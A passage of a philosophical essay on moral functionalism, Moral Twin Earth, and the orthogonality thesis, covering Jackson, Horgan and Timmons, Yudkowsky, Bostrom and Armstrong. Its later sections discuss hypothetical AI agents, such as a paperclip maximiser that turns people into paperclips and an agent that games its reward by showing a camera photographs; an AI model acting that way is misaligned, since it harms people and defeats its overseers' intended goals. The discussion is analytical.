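Jackson and Pettit's main evidence is the way philosophers argue about ethics. Critics of utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness, say that it would sometimes permit punishing the innocent, which conflicts with an input clause. They also say that it requires the best act however great the sacrifice, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern the other two kinds of clause. Utilitarians reply that the conflicts disappear on careful reflection. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians could show this for every objection, the argument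 would be over. They think moral functionalism explains why, because the utilitarians would have shown that maximising happiness fills the whole role that defines rightness.

This describes moral philosophy well, but it is weaker as evidence about what moral words mean. Astronomers test theories of the planets against observations without assuming that the observations give "planet" its meaning. A realist like Moore could treat moral intuitions the same way, as fallible evidence about rightness.

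### Taking the moral words out

If the clauses define "right" partly by means of "wrong", and "wrong" partly by means of "right", the definition looks circular. Jackson and Pettit avoid the circle with a method that Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed for the theoretical terms of science. A toy morality with two moral words and three clauses is enough to show how it works:

1. Hurting an unwilling person for fun is wrong. (input)
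2. An act is right if and only if it is not wrong. (internal role)
3. People who believe that an act is wrong tend to avoid it. (output)

The first step is to treat "right" and "wrong" as names of properties and replace each name, wherever it occurs, with a variable. Put x₁ for rightness and x₂ for wrongness:

1. Hurting an unwilling person for fun has x₂.
2. An act has x₁ if and only if it lacks x₂.
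3. People who believe that an act has x₂ tend to avoid it.

Call these three lines together T(x₁, x₂). They no longer contain a moral word. The next step is to say that some pair of properties makes all three lines true, and to define a right act as one that has the first property of the pair:

*y is right if and only if there are properties x₁ and x₂ such that y has x₁ and T(x₁, x₂).*

Real folk morality has many more words and clauses, but the definition has the same form:

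*y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, ..., xₙ such that y has xᵢ and T(x₁, ..., xₙ),*

where xᵢ is the variable that replaced "rightness". "Wrong", "good" and the rest get matching definitions, so the method defines all the moral words at once and uses none of them to do it.

To apply the toy definition, we need properties that fit it. Let x₂ be *causing more suffering than some available alternative*, and let x₁ be *not doing so*. This pair fits because hurting someone for fun causes more suffering than leaving her alone, an act has one property exactly when it lacks the other, and most people avoid acts that they think cause needless suffering. But another pair fits about equally well, with x₂ as *treating somebody in a way she would refuse* and x₁ as *not doing so*. Suppose someone secretly reads a friend's diary and the friend never finds out. The first pair makes this right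 if it causes no more suffering than leaving the diary shut. The second pair makes it wrong because the friend would have refused, but under the definition's second clause no act is both right and wrong.

The definition therefore works only if one set of properties fits better than any other, and three clauses are too few to guarantee this. A fourth might say that it is wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot. If the riot would have caused more suffering than the punishment, this clause excludes the first pair and leaves the second. Jackson hopes that the whole of folk morality excludes every set but one.

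According to Elliott and Isserow's *Moral Kombat*, a moral word refers to the property that best fits its role (the "best deserver"), even if the fit is imperfect, provided it is good enough. People's everyday beliefs about physics confuse weight with mass, and their moral beliefs may contain similar mistakes. Moral functionalists can therefore say that a widely held moral opinion is false, even though moral opinions give moral words their meaning.

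The third clause raises a different difficulty, which Robinson noticed in Jackson's examples (*Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*). A physicist who defined "electron" by this method would use clauses about what electrons do, not what people do when they believe in electrons. But Jackson's output clauses are nearly all about the effects of moral *judgments*. If we judge a man to be dangerous, we treat him with caution whether or not he is dangerous, so our caution doesn't help identify what danger is. It is similarly unclear why our reluctance to do what we judge wrong should help identify wrongness.

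Robinson traces these clauses to Jackson's further belief that a property has value because it would be rational for us to desire it. Jackson wrote in 1998 that whatever objectivity value has depends on facts about desires, such as whether they converge, whether they are stable, and what idealised versions of ourselves would want. If folk morality contains this idea, the theories of idealised desire become proposals about which property plays the role of rightness.

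### Why Jackson thinks rightness is a descriptive property

Moore could accept that rightness plays a certain role in our thinking but insist that only moral words can express the property that plays this role. Jackson's argument against this starts from the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral.

Every possible right act has a complete description, in non-moral words, of the act and the world it belongs to. Joining all these descriptions with "or" gives one long description, D. Every right act fits D, because D includes its own description. Every act that fits D is also right, because it matches some right act in every non-moral respect, and supervenience rules out a moral difference between two such acts. So "right" and D apply to exactly the same acts in every possible situation. Jackson holds that properties are the same if they belong to the same things in every possible situation.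 It follows that rightness is a descriptive property, one that non-moral words can express.

Critics usually attack the last premise. A triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, and vice versa, but having equal sides and having equal angles seem to be different properties. Jackson replies that they are one property, which we can pick out in two ways. D is also endlessly long, and may look like a list of unrelated cases. Jackson answers that people learn to use "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they could not do if right acts had no pattern in common.

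Jackson and Pettit also make an argument from supervenience that does not need the disputed premise. If their formula is correct, the non-moral facts settle which properties fill the roles and which acts have them, so two acts that are alike in all non-moral respects must be alike morally. Moore has to accept this too, but without their explanation for it. They add that Moore's followers would have trouble explaining how anyone knows which acts have the special property, or how an English speaker's "morally good" and a Croatian's "moralno dobro" came to refer to the same one.

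Jackson answers Moore's open question argument by limiting what he claims we can know from the meaning of "right" alone. In a passage that Robinson quotes, Jackson says we can know in this way only that an act is right if and only if it has whatever property plays the rightness role. We still have to discover which property that is, so a person can understand "right" perfectly and sensibly ask whether it is right to maximise happiness.

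Someone might also doubt the formula itself. Smith's comparison with grammar helps here too. Elliott and Isserow apply it to folk morality, saying that people may follow its principles without being able to write them down, and might even deny them if asked. Yudkowsky's "right" also names such a standard. A follower of Moore can still imagine an act that satisfies every clause and ask whether it is *really* right. Jackson and Pettit think that no question remains. The doubt does have some force if the clauses come from a society with bad moral opinions.

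### The morality people would end up with

In a slaveholding society, nearly everybody might accept the clause that slavery is permissible. Another problem is that present-day opinion is inconsistent. In the trolley problem, someone can save several people from a runaway trolley, but one other person will die as a result. People's first responses to different versions of the problem often conflict. No set of properties can satisfy contradictory clauses, so a philosopher who took every opinion literally would end up an error theorist.

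Jackson therefore defines moral words by their place in *mature folk morality*, the moral opinions people will hold once they have debated their present ones and thought them through. If people die out or stop reflecting too soon, mature folk morality is what they would have reached. He has in mind the procedure John Rawls described, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about cases to fit each other until the two agree.

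Robinson points out that what people will end up believing, what they would believe in better circumstances and what they should believe may all differ. He worries that a mature morality could be "bogus". If everyone next year took the pill that makes killing seem good, the morality that eventually survived debate might recommend killing. To exclude this result, Jackson needs an account of which changes of mind count as critical reflection. Ordinary people would also have to be committed to that account already, since it is supposed to help fix what they mean by "wrong" now. Robinson doubts that they are, because people who disagree deeply about morality tend to disagree about what counts as reflecting well.

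Even with the pill excluded, reflection might lead different people to different moralities. Smith said that if fully rational agents would not converge, there would be no moral facts. Jackson expected convergence, but in 1998 he said that if it failed, we should read his account as defining rightness *for* a particular moral community, meaning a group of people who would converge with each other.

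In their 2023 restatement, Jackson and Pettit give both an optimistic and a pessimistic answer. The optimistic answer is that people will come to agree about the most important clauses of all three kinds, leaving philosophers to find the theory that makes the best sense of them. Jackson and Pettit offer evidence that many moral philosophers are optimists: they keep publishing books and giving talks, which would be odd if they had no hope of convincing anyone. But this shows only that philosophers hope to persuade some people, and Jackson and Pettit concede that the hope of agreeing on one theory may be vain.

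On the pessimistic answer, several internally consistent moralities survive reflection. They overlap a great deal, but their moral words do not have exactly the same meanings. Many disputes between their adherents would still be substantive because of the overlap. Others would be verbal, like Robinson's example of two people arguing over whether a hotel room with a divan has a sofa, when one of them uses "sofa" only for something with a back. Jackson and Pettit consider such verbal disputes a significant drawback, since disagreements about abortion and mercy killing are among the most important that people have, but they are willing to accept it if they must.

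They also deny that this drawback is unique to their theory. Whether two people mean the same thing by a word is an empirical question on any account of moral language, and intending to mean what others mean does not settle it. Someone who hears that a boxer lost "on a TKO" may intend to use the term as boxing fans do and still have to ask them what it means. This is true, but the theories still differ. For a moral functionalist, a deep enough disagreement about what is right is itself a reason to think that two people mean different things by "right", whereas for Moore it is not, because on his view their opinions do not define the word.

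Robinson objects to Jackson's fallback with a dilemma. If each person alive today already belongs to a definite moral community, whose eventual morality fixes what they mean by moral words, then some of today's moral arguments are merely verbal. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what the communities are. If people do not yet belong to definite communities, then either their present opinions fix what they mean, which makes mature folk morality irrelevant, or their words are vague on exactly the questions they argue about.

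He also doubts that people's general willingness to accept the results of reflection can outweigh their firm convictions in determining what they mean. An author may write in her preface that some of the book's claims are surely false without taking back any particular claim.

Jackson and Pettit call themselves realists, but by "realism" they mean only that moral words ascribe properties and that some things have those properties, whether or not the properties are stance-independent. Moral functionalism does not guarantee realism even in this weak sense, because there may be no properties that fill the roles common morality gives to moral words. An error theorist could argue, for instance, that believing an act right must by itself bring a desire to do it, and that no property could make this true. Jackson and Pettit would rather relax that requirement, just as physicists kept believing in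 atoms after giving up the part of the definition that said nothing could split them.

They also argue that moral language helps people settle competing claims and cooperate, and that this success would be hard to explain if moral words referred to nothing. An expressivist could reply that pressing one another to share the same attitudes also helps people cooperate, whether or not their words describe anything.

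### Moral Twin Earth

In 1991 the American philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment about two peoples whose moral words track different properties. They first used it against Richard Boyd, who held, roughly, that a word refers to a property if causal connections between the two tend over time to make what people say with the word approximately true of the property. On this view, "good" refers to a property in much the same way as "water" does.

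Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, and has a country whose people speak what sounds like English. They use the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to evaluate actions, people and institutions. They usually do what they call "right", and they treat such considerations as especially important, often as overriding, when they decide how to act. But different natural properties regulate the words on the two planets. In the thought experiment, people on Earth apply "right" in a broadly consequentialist way and would go on doing so after any amount of reflection. People on Moral Twin Earth use the word according to a morality of duties, which overlaps a good deal with Earth's morality but sometimes conflicts with it.

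A visitor from Earth says giving to charity is obligatory, and her host on another planet says it is not. (Elliott and Isserow use these two claims in their version of the story.) They agree about what the charity does with the money, and each is correctly applying the morality of her own planet. Do the two women disagree?

In Putnam's original story, the liquid in Twin Earth's rivers is XYZ, and most philosophers say that "water" has different meanings on the two planets. A visitor who said "Water is H2O" would not contradict a host who said "Water is XYZ". If moral words worked the same way, it should seem just as natural to say that the visitor and her host are talking about different things when they use moral words. Horgan and Timmons think it seems far more natural to say that the two peoples mean the same by their moral words and have different moral beliefs. They conclude that Boyd's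 theory is wrong about what moral words mean.

The intuition that we disagree with another people depends on how closely their practice resembles ours. Elliott and Isserow imagine a people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and who say that "obligatory" acts promote fat loss and longer life. We would probably decide they were talking about fitness. The people of Moral Twin Earth seem to disagree with us because they use their words as we do, to guide decisions and settle arguments.

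Horgan and Timmons used the story to argue against Jackson in *Analytical moral functionalism meets moral twin earth* (2009). Let f be the property that fills the role of "obligatory" in Earth's folk morality, and g the property that fills the corresponding role on Moral Twin Earth. By Jackson's method, the visitor's claim is true if and only if giving to charity has f, and the host's denial is true if and only if it lacks g. An act can have f and lack g, so both women may be right, and neither has contradicted the other. Appealing to mature folk morality does not help if the two moralities would remain different after reflection, because Jackson's fallback then implies that each community has its own rightness.

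Horgan and Timmons also objected that if folk morality defines our moral concepts, then people with a different folk morality lack the concepts of goodness and rightness and could not understand what the visitor was saying. They called a theory with this result "objectionably human-centred".

People who have taken the pill would be another case of Moral Twin Earth. If their word "right" still guides their decisions and their praise and blame, we would naturally say that they now hold terrible moral views. Moral functionalism suggests instead that their "right" is a new word that sounds like the old one.

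### Whether the two peoples disagree

Some philosophers accept the conclusion that Horgan and Timmons find absurd. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several critics advise naturalists to say that the two peoples only appear to disagree.

Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, uses this to answer an argument from Sharon Street, a philosopher who works on evolution and ethics. Street has argued that our ancestors could have evolved to hold any of a vast number of moralities. If those moralities contradict one another, at most one of them is right, and we would need extraordinary luck to have evolved that one. Dogramaci replies that this problem arises only if communities with different moralities genuinely disagree. If each community has its own moral concepts and mostly applies them correctly, they can all be mostly right.

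Whether this is so depends on what determines which thing a belief is about. One influential proposal is that, within certain limits, the correct interpretation of a community is the one that makes as many of its beliefs true as possible. Suppose an Aztec thinks it permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian thinks the heart must stay in the body. On this proposal, they may have different concepts of permission, and both beliefs may be true.

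Harman and Street draw a relativist conclusion from similar reasoning. Dogramaci thinks they put the community's moral code, m, in the wrong place:

- relativism: reason(x₁, ..., xₙ, m)
- Dogramaci: reasonₘ(x₁, ..., xₙ)

Relativists hold that a claim about reasons is partly about a moral code, so the claim may become false if the code changes. Street accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. On Dogramaci's view, the code only determines which concept a community has. "Snow is white" expresses a truth because of how English works, but the sentence is about snow. Similarly, our claim that Caligula has reason to stop is about Caligula and his victims, and it is true whatever his attitudes are.

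The step from the first line to the second is currying, with the moral code as the input supplied in advance. This makes our moral judgments independent of Caligula's mind, but a community of Caligulas could do the same with a concept that recommends torture, and be right by its own standards. Dogramaci knows that some people will find this horrifying and ask how we know that we have the right moral concepts. He answers that the word "right" there already expresses one of our concepts, so there is no further standard to ask about. Anyone who wanted morality to show that the Caligulas are making a mistake will find this unsatisfying.

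Robbie Williams has argued for the opposite result. He holds that the correct interpretation makes people as rational as possible, which may not make most of their beliefs true. Suppose the true morality is Kantian and Sally, after careful thought, becomes a utilitarian. She still blames people for acts she judges wrong, so Williams thinks she has our concept of wrongness and misapplies it. Suzy moves from "this fails to maximise pleasure" to "this is wrong" without any theory in between, and it is indeterminate whether she shares our concept. Williams thinks most people in moral error resemble Sally. Dogramaci thinks they resemble Suzy, since a man eating a pork chop does not first consult a theory of animals. Dogramaci admits that this is an empirical question, but he answers it from common sense and cites no studies of how people reach their moral judgments.

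Dogramaci also says that he has no firm intuition of disagreement about such remote communities, and cites surveys in which many people apparently saw no real disagreement between rival moral parties. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, grants that people have the intuition but denies that it is evidence about what moral words mean. Linguists rely on speakers' judgments about their own language, but Horgan and Timmons ask English speakers about Twin English, which by stipulation none of them speaks. This is easy to miss because the hosts' words in the story, "good" and "right", look like English. If they were "G" and "R", it would be clearer that the question is how to translate a foreign language.

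The obvious objection is that philosophers trust the same kind of judgment in Putnam's story about water. Dowell replies that this shows only that either both judgments are good evidence or neither is. Both would be good evidence if everyone who can use a word implicitly knew which property determines what it applies to, because a description of a distant planet could then bring out that knowledge. She thinks this requires too much of people learning a language, and sketches a less demanding account of what they need to know, though she allows that her arguments are not conclusive.

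Jackson cannot easily adopt this defence as a whole. Dowell names him as a supporter of the demanding picture, and he relies on speakers' judgments about imagined cases to find out what folk morality contains. He could still accept her narrower point that competence in English gives nobody special insight into Twin English. In 2013 Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuitions in another way, and Horgan and Timmons defended them against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

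A third approach is to accept that the words differ in meaning and that the speakers still disagree. Elliott and Isserow argue that disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and requires neither shared meanings nor contradictory sentences. On this view, the visitor and her host can disagree even if both sentences are true. The same idea might apply to disagreement with minds that compute something other than our "right".

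Before Horgan and Timmons used their story against Jackson, Robinson had developed a version of this approach, which he calls *ethical quasi-relativism*. In his first example, two people seem to disagree about whether a footballer may punch the ball. If one is talking about Australian football and the other about soccer, the dispute ends as soon as they notice. Two people who disagree about euthanasia may also be applying different concepts correctly. One person's concept of rightness treats human life as sacrosanct, while the other's gives great weight to well-being and autonomy. But pointing out this difference does not end their dispute.

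To explain the difference, Robinson borrows the British philosopher Michael Dummett's distinction between the conditions for applying a concept and the consequences of applying it. Someone who could recognise every winning position in chess, but did not know that players try to win, would not have fully grasped what winning is. Applying a concept of rightness likewise has consequences for what people do and how they feel about what others do. The two people arguing about euthanasia have different conditions for calling an act "right", but they want to attach the same consequences to the word. Their two concepts often cannot exist side by side as two codes of football can, because a society has to decide whether to allow euthanasia.

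This explains why Moral Twin Earth feels like disagreement, and Jackson could accept much of it. But Robinson thinks that in some disputes of this kind there is no neutral standpoint from which either side is mistaken. If so, Jackson could still say that the visitor and her host disagree, but he could no longer claim that at least one of them is wrong. Horgan and Timmons's intuition seemed to support that claim.

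*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) takes up the practical conflict that remains even if both peoples speak truly. It argues that the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in a 2025 work, notes this conflict but misses its importance for deciding what to do. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might learn everything about what is right and what is "right" in her hosts' sense, and still have to choose which to consult. Neither body of knowledge seems to settle that choice. Dogramaci's reply about the right moral concepts can be made here too. If she asks which she *ought* to consult, her "ought" belongs to one language or the other, and the question has an answer within that language. But she can ask it in both languages and get two different answers, and she would still have to decide whether to give her money away.

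## From 2008: the argument that a mind could have any ultimate goal

David Hume's theory of motivation implies that moral knowledge alone would not settle what the visitor to Moral Twin Earth chooses to do. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason discovers facts, including which actions lead to which results, but that only a passion, or what we would now call a desire, can move anyone to act. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Hume let people call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work. The pill that makes killing a terminal value does not produce unreasonable desires in this sense, unlike the pill that makes people believe the dead wake up in paradise.

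In 1895 Lewis Carroll, who was a mathematician as well as a children's writer, published a short dialogue about a similar gap within reasoning itself. Yudkowsky retold it in July 2008 in *Created Already In Motion*. Achilles wants the Tortoise to follow a step from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
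- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise grants A and B but not Z. Achilles gets him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The Tortoise adds C to his list and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and so on. Other reasoners who hold A, B and C start believing Z, but the Tortoise never does, so no further premise will help.

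Yudkowsky calls such a process a *dynamic*, meaning something that happens in a mind rather than information the mind stores. A rock has no dynamics of this kind, so nobody can persuade it of anything. He uses an invented word, "fuzzle", to make the same point about action. A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that a toddler is on the tracks, but it will do nothing unless it also has a process that turns whatever it labels "fuzzle" into movement. Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle things is itself fuzzle only repeats Achilles's mistake.

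A process runs without being told to, so one reader was wrong to object that the mind would need a second process to tell it to run the first. Another reader objected, more seriously, that "fuzzle" as Yudkowsky describes it could mean whatever the mind chooses to do, and people choose many things that they do not think right. The example shows that a mind needs some process leading from its judgments to its movements. Motivational internalists and externalists disagree about whether *moral* judgments must have such a process attached.

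### Counting minds and building them

A few days earlier, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky had asked whether any argument could persuade every possible mind. He considered all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, which allows about two to the power of a trillion specifications. A claim about *every* such mind has that many chances to be false, so he expected that at least one possible mind would reject any given argument, however convincing we find it.

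Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

But large numbers do not prove much here. There are also infinitely many computer programs, and Alan Turing proved that none of them can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. Each program is a chance for Turing's claim to be false, but a general fact about programs rules them all out. Someone who thinks that intelligence brings morality with it believes that a similar fact rules out intelligent, immoral minds. Also, most strings of a trillion bits would not specify a working mind. Gillis, in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, complains that people who stress the size of the space have neglected its boundaries, which are quite sharp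 in physics, mathematics and computer science.

Yudkowsky's other argument, which does not depend on numbers, starts with a mind in which a certain transistor outputs +3 volts when the mind accepts some persuasive argument. An engineer could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. At the crucial moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so the second mind rejects the argument. Nothing in physics forbids this. Anyone who believes that the argument must convince every mind has to believe that something the engineer never put there would stop the grey man. Yudkowsky thinks people find this plausible because they picture a reasonable ghost inside the machine that reads the program and overrules the bad parts.

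Someone could reply that a system with a trapdoor in it isn't really a mind. Yudkowsky had already answered this in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, where he points out that one can always define "mind" to exclude whatever works differently from oneself. Such a definition would not stop the excluded system from acting. A better reply is that the grey man makes a mind reject one argument at one moment, and a mind with a trapdoor under every inference would be unable to plan anything. The example shows that no argument can force agreement from every physical system, but not yet that a mind could be brilliant in every other way and have any goal.

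The example works just as well for arithmetic, since an engineer could put the trapdoor under the transistor that registers agreement to 2 + 2 = 4. Yudkowsky accepts this and adds a case from probability. Someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A rule from the French mathematician Laplace gives the next ball a probability of (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7, of being red. Yudkowsky says another reasoner could obey the laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. That reasoner might start out certain that the barrel held six red balls and six white ones. If nobody puts the drawn balls back, two red and five white remain.

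The two reasoners made different assumptions before the first draw, and someone who assumed nothing could not learn anything from the balls. If we strip a mind of every assumption, Yudkowsky says, we get a rock, not a perfectly open-minded philosopher. He concludes that the power to persuade every possible mind cannot be what makes a belief justified or objective. A reader of *Created Already In Motion* objected that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place. This is true, and it applies to our own starting points in ethics too.

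### Pebble sorters and paperclips

Yudkowsky's August 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about a species that cares only about making "correct" heaps of pebbles but can't say what makes a heap correct. Early on they made heaps of 23 and 29, and everyone approved. Then a leader called Biko declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers copied it for centuries, until educated opinion turned against 91 and people scattered the heaps. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957. It ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, and even the side that had favoured 1,957 reluctantly gave way.

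The story never mentions prime numbers, but a heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles. Thirteen is prime, while 91 looks prime but is 7 × 13, and 1,957 is 19 × 103. Because 13 divides 91, the pebble sorters treat "But… 13!" as an argument against heaps of 91, though they can't say why it is one.

Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, infer from this history of disagreement that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. They warn that an artificial intelligence might settle on heaps of 8. The other pebble sorters find that absurd. They reason that smarter creatures have always made better heaps, so a machine far smarter than any pebble sorter would surely see which heaps were correct. They think that if Biko had built a machine to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would have noticed the mistake as it grew more intelligent and rewritten its own goal.

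A reader who has spotted the primes can see that both sides are wrong. The relativists are wrong because 91 is divisible by 7 whatever anyone thinks. But Biko's machine would find the factors of 91 in an instant and go on making heaps of 91. To decide whether to change its goal it would need some standard, and the only one it has is the number of heaps of 91. Rewriting itself to prefer 101 would mean fewer of those. One reader pointed out that a clever machine that the sorters had told to make *correct* heaps would work out that they meant primes. So a great deal depends on which goal the builders give the machine, and intelligence does not make up for giving it the wrong one. (Whether the machine and its makers would disagree about what is *correct*, or merely want different things, became a long dispute of its own.)

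The best-known imaginary mind of this kind is the *paperclip maximiser*, an agent that wants only to make paperclips. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it to a 2003 work by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. If it became powerful enough, it would make paperclips out of everything on Earth, including people, without needing to hate them. It might understand human morality perfectly well without wanting to follow it, just as human readers understand correct heaps without wanting to build any.

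### Possible, buildable and likely

Bostrom (2012) named the *orthogonality thesis* and gave its standard statement in *The Superintelligent Will*. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. Bostrom treats intelligence and final goals as two such lines and claims that, in principle, an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent that is highly intelligent in this sense could have the final goal of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

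He thinks people resist the idea because they judge the variety of minds by the variety of human beings. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had brains that were nearly identical in structure, though they seem about as different as two people can be. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

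Bostrom's main reason is that a search for the best plan works the same way whatever the goal. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's score, the same search that found the quickest way to win will find the quickest way to lose. Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate would also support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire them. He adds that someone might build a powerful planner with nothing like human beliefs and desires.

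People who cite the thesis may mean that a brilliant mind with a bizarre goal is *possible*, that somebody could *build* one, or that one is *likely* to arise. Bostrom claims only that such a mind is possible, and he says in a note that this does not imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal. The grey man and the count of possible minds are also relevant only to whether such a mind is possible.

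In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Armstrong tried to show that minds with arbitrary goals could be built as well as exist in principle. He conceded that the thesis is false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others would take planets' worth of material to write down. He set those aside and considered AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns to get as much reward as possible from any environment. We can tie AIXI's reward to any goal we can measure. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagined giving it the job of designing an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must say that even this designer would fail, and so would a human society with a million years and huge resources.

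This argument has a gap. An agent rewarded whenever a camera counts a paperclip might get more reward by showing the camera photographs of paperclips, and then its goal is reward, not paperclips. Armstrong acknowledges that measuring a goal raises subtle issues, but sets them aside.

His arguments about machines that people could build are more practical. Human beings already include saints, serial killers, accountants and conceptual artists, so if engineers can build minds like ours, they can presumably build minds with any of those people's goals. Threats could extend the range further, since a person with a gun to her head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Engineers could build a similar arrangement into a single machine, where one part checks for progress toward an arbitrary goal and another part does the thinking and is punished if there is no progress.

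For machines more intelligent than people, Armstrong imagines an *oracle*, which accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. If engineers connected it to a mind of ordinary ability that wanted paperclips, the pair would pursue paperclips with superhuman skill. Anyone who denies this must hold either that nobody could build an oracle or that it would stop answering accurately when the wrong agent asked. He also argues against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on the same few goals. This would require designers with other goals to fail every time they tried to prevent it, even when they knew about the danger. He quotes a commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

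Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the final goals of machines that people could build. This conclusion is weaker than the thesis itself, which he does not claim to have proved for such machines.

None of this shows that a paperclip maximiser is *likely*. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises writers for defending the modest claim about possibility and then relying on a stronger one, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Counting possible goals encourages this mistake. Even if nearly all of them are bad for us, we can't infer that a new mind's goals will probably be bad for us unless its builders pick a goal at random. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because so few possible amino acid sequences work.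 Armstrong himself expects the first designers to aim at a narrow target, though they may miss it.

For forecasting, the thesis shows at most that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that knowing a trained system is very good at means-ends reasoning does not assure us that it cares about human welfare or the objective moral good, so we should not be extremely confident about its goals before anyone uses it. Bostrom goes a little further when he says that it would be easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That is an engineering claim, and it needs evidence from building such machines.

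*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a fair point about organisms, and Bostrom made a similar one when he said that an evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring. But he added that an artificial mind need not care about any of these. We can use evolution to predict what evolved minds will value, and perhaps what machines that learn from them will value, but not to show that other kinds of minds are impossible.

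### Agony on a Tuesday

An agent can plan well and still have goals that seem irrational. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pleasure and pain except what will happen to him on Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but when he plans ahead, he always chooses agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, but Parfit still thought his preferences were irrational.

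Sharon Street defended Parfit's man in a 2009 paper. She holds that what people have reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, so someone with strange but fully coherent values is not making a mistake. She calls such people *ideally coherent eccentrics*. One is Caligula, who she accepts has reason to torture people, and Parfit's man seems to be another.

According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply on a philosophy blog, Street thinks the case is less clear than it looks. If the man's preferences change at midnight, he is almost like two agents in conflict, one arranging for the other to suffer and the other trying to undo that. So she imagines Indy, whose preferences never change. Because of an odd evolutionary history, Indy feels calmly detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Since he does not suffer from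 Tuesday's pain in the ordinary way, it seems sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

The blog's objection is that Indy does not really care about the calendar. If someone locked him in a dungeon, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He could also be offered a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, with a machine making him believe the Tuesday was a Wednesday so that he felt all of it. A man who was truly indifferent to Tuesdays as such would choose the intense suffering. If Indy does so, he no longer seems sane, and if he chooses the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays.

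This is a good objection to using Indy as an example, but Street can still say that a being who sincerely made the second choice would be so unlike us that we couldn't judge it by our feelings about sane and insane people. Here the blog relies on intuition, and concludes only that the pure case *seems* as irrational as ever.

Bostrom also discusses Parfit's man, but he doesn't need to decide whether the man's preference is irrational. The orthogonality thesis requires only that the man could be excellent at getting what he wants. Hume made the stronger claim that such a preference could not be contrary to reason. If Parfit is right and Hume is wrong, an agent can be coherent and highly intelligent and still be mistaken about what to want. A moral realist can then say that Caligula and the paperclip maximiser are mistaken in this way.

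### Whether agency or suffering brings morality with it

Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher in the Kantian tradition, who argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of every other. Gewirth reasons roughly that whenever I act, I treat my purpose as worth achieving. I can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must claim a right to them. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes. Others are agents too, so I contradict myself if I deny them the same right.

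The paperclip maximiser can avoid the contradiction by never claiming a right. It needs to be free to act so that there will be more paperclips, but it does not have to think that anyone else *ought* to leave it alone. It can even apply its principle to everybody, valuing anyone's freedom, including its own, as far as that freedom leads to paperclips.

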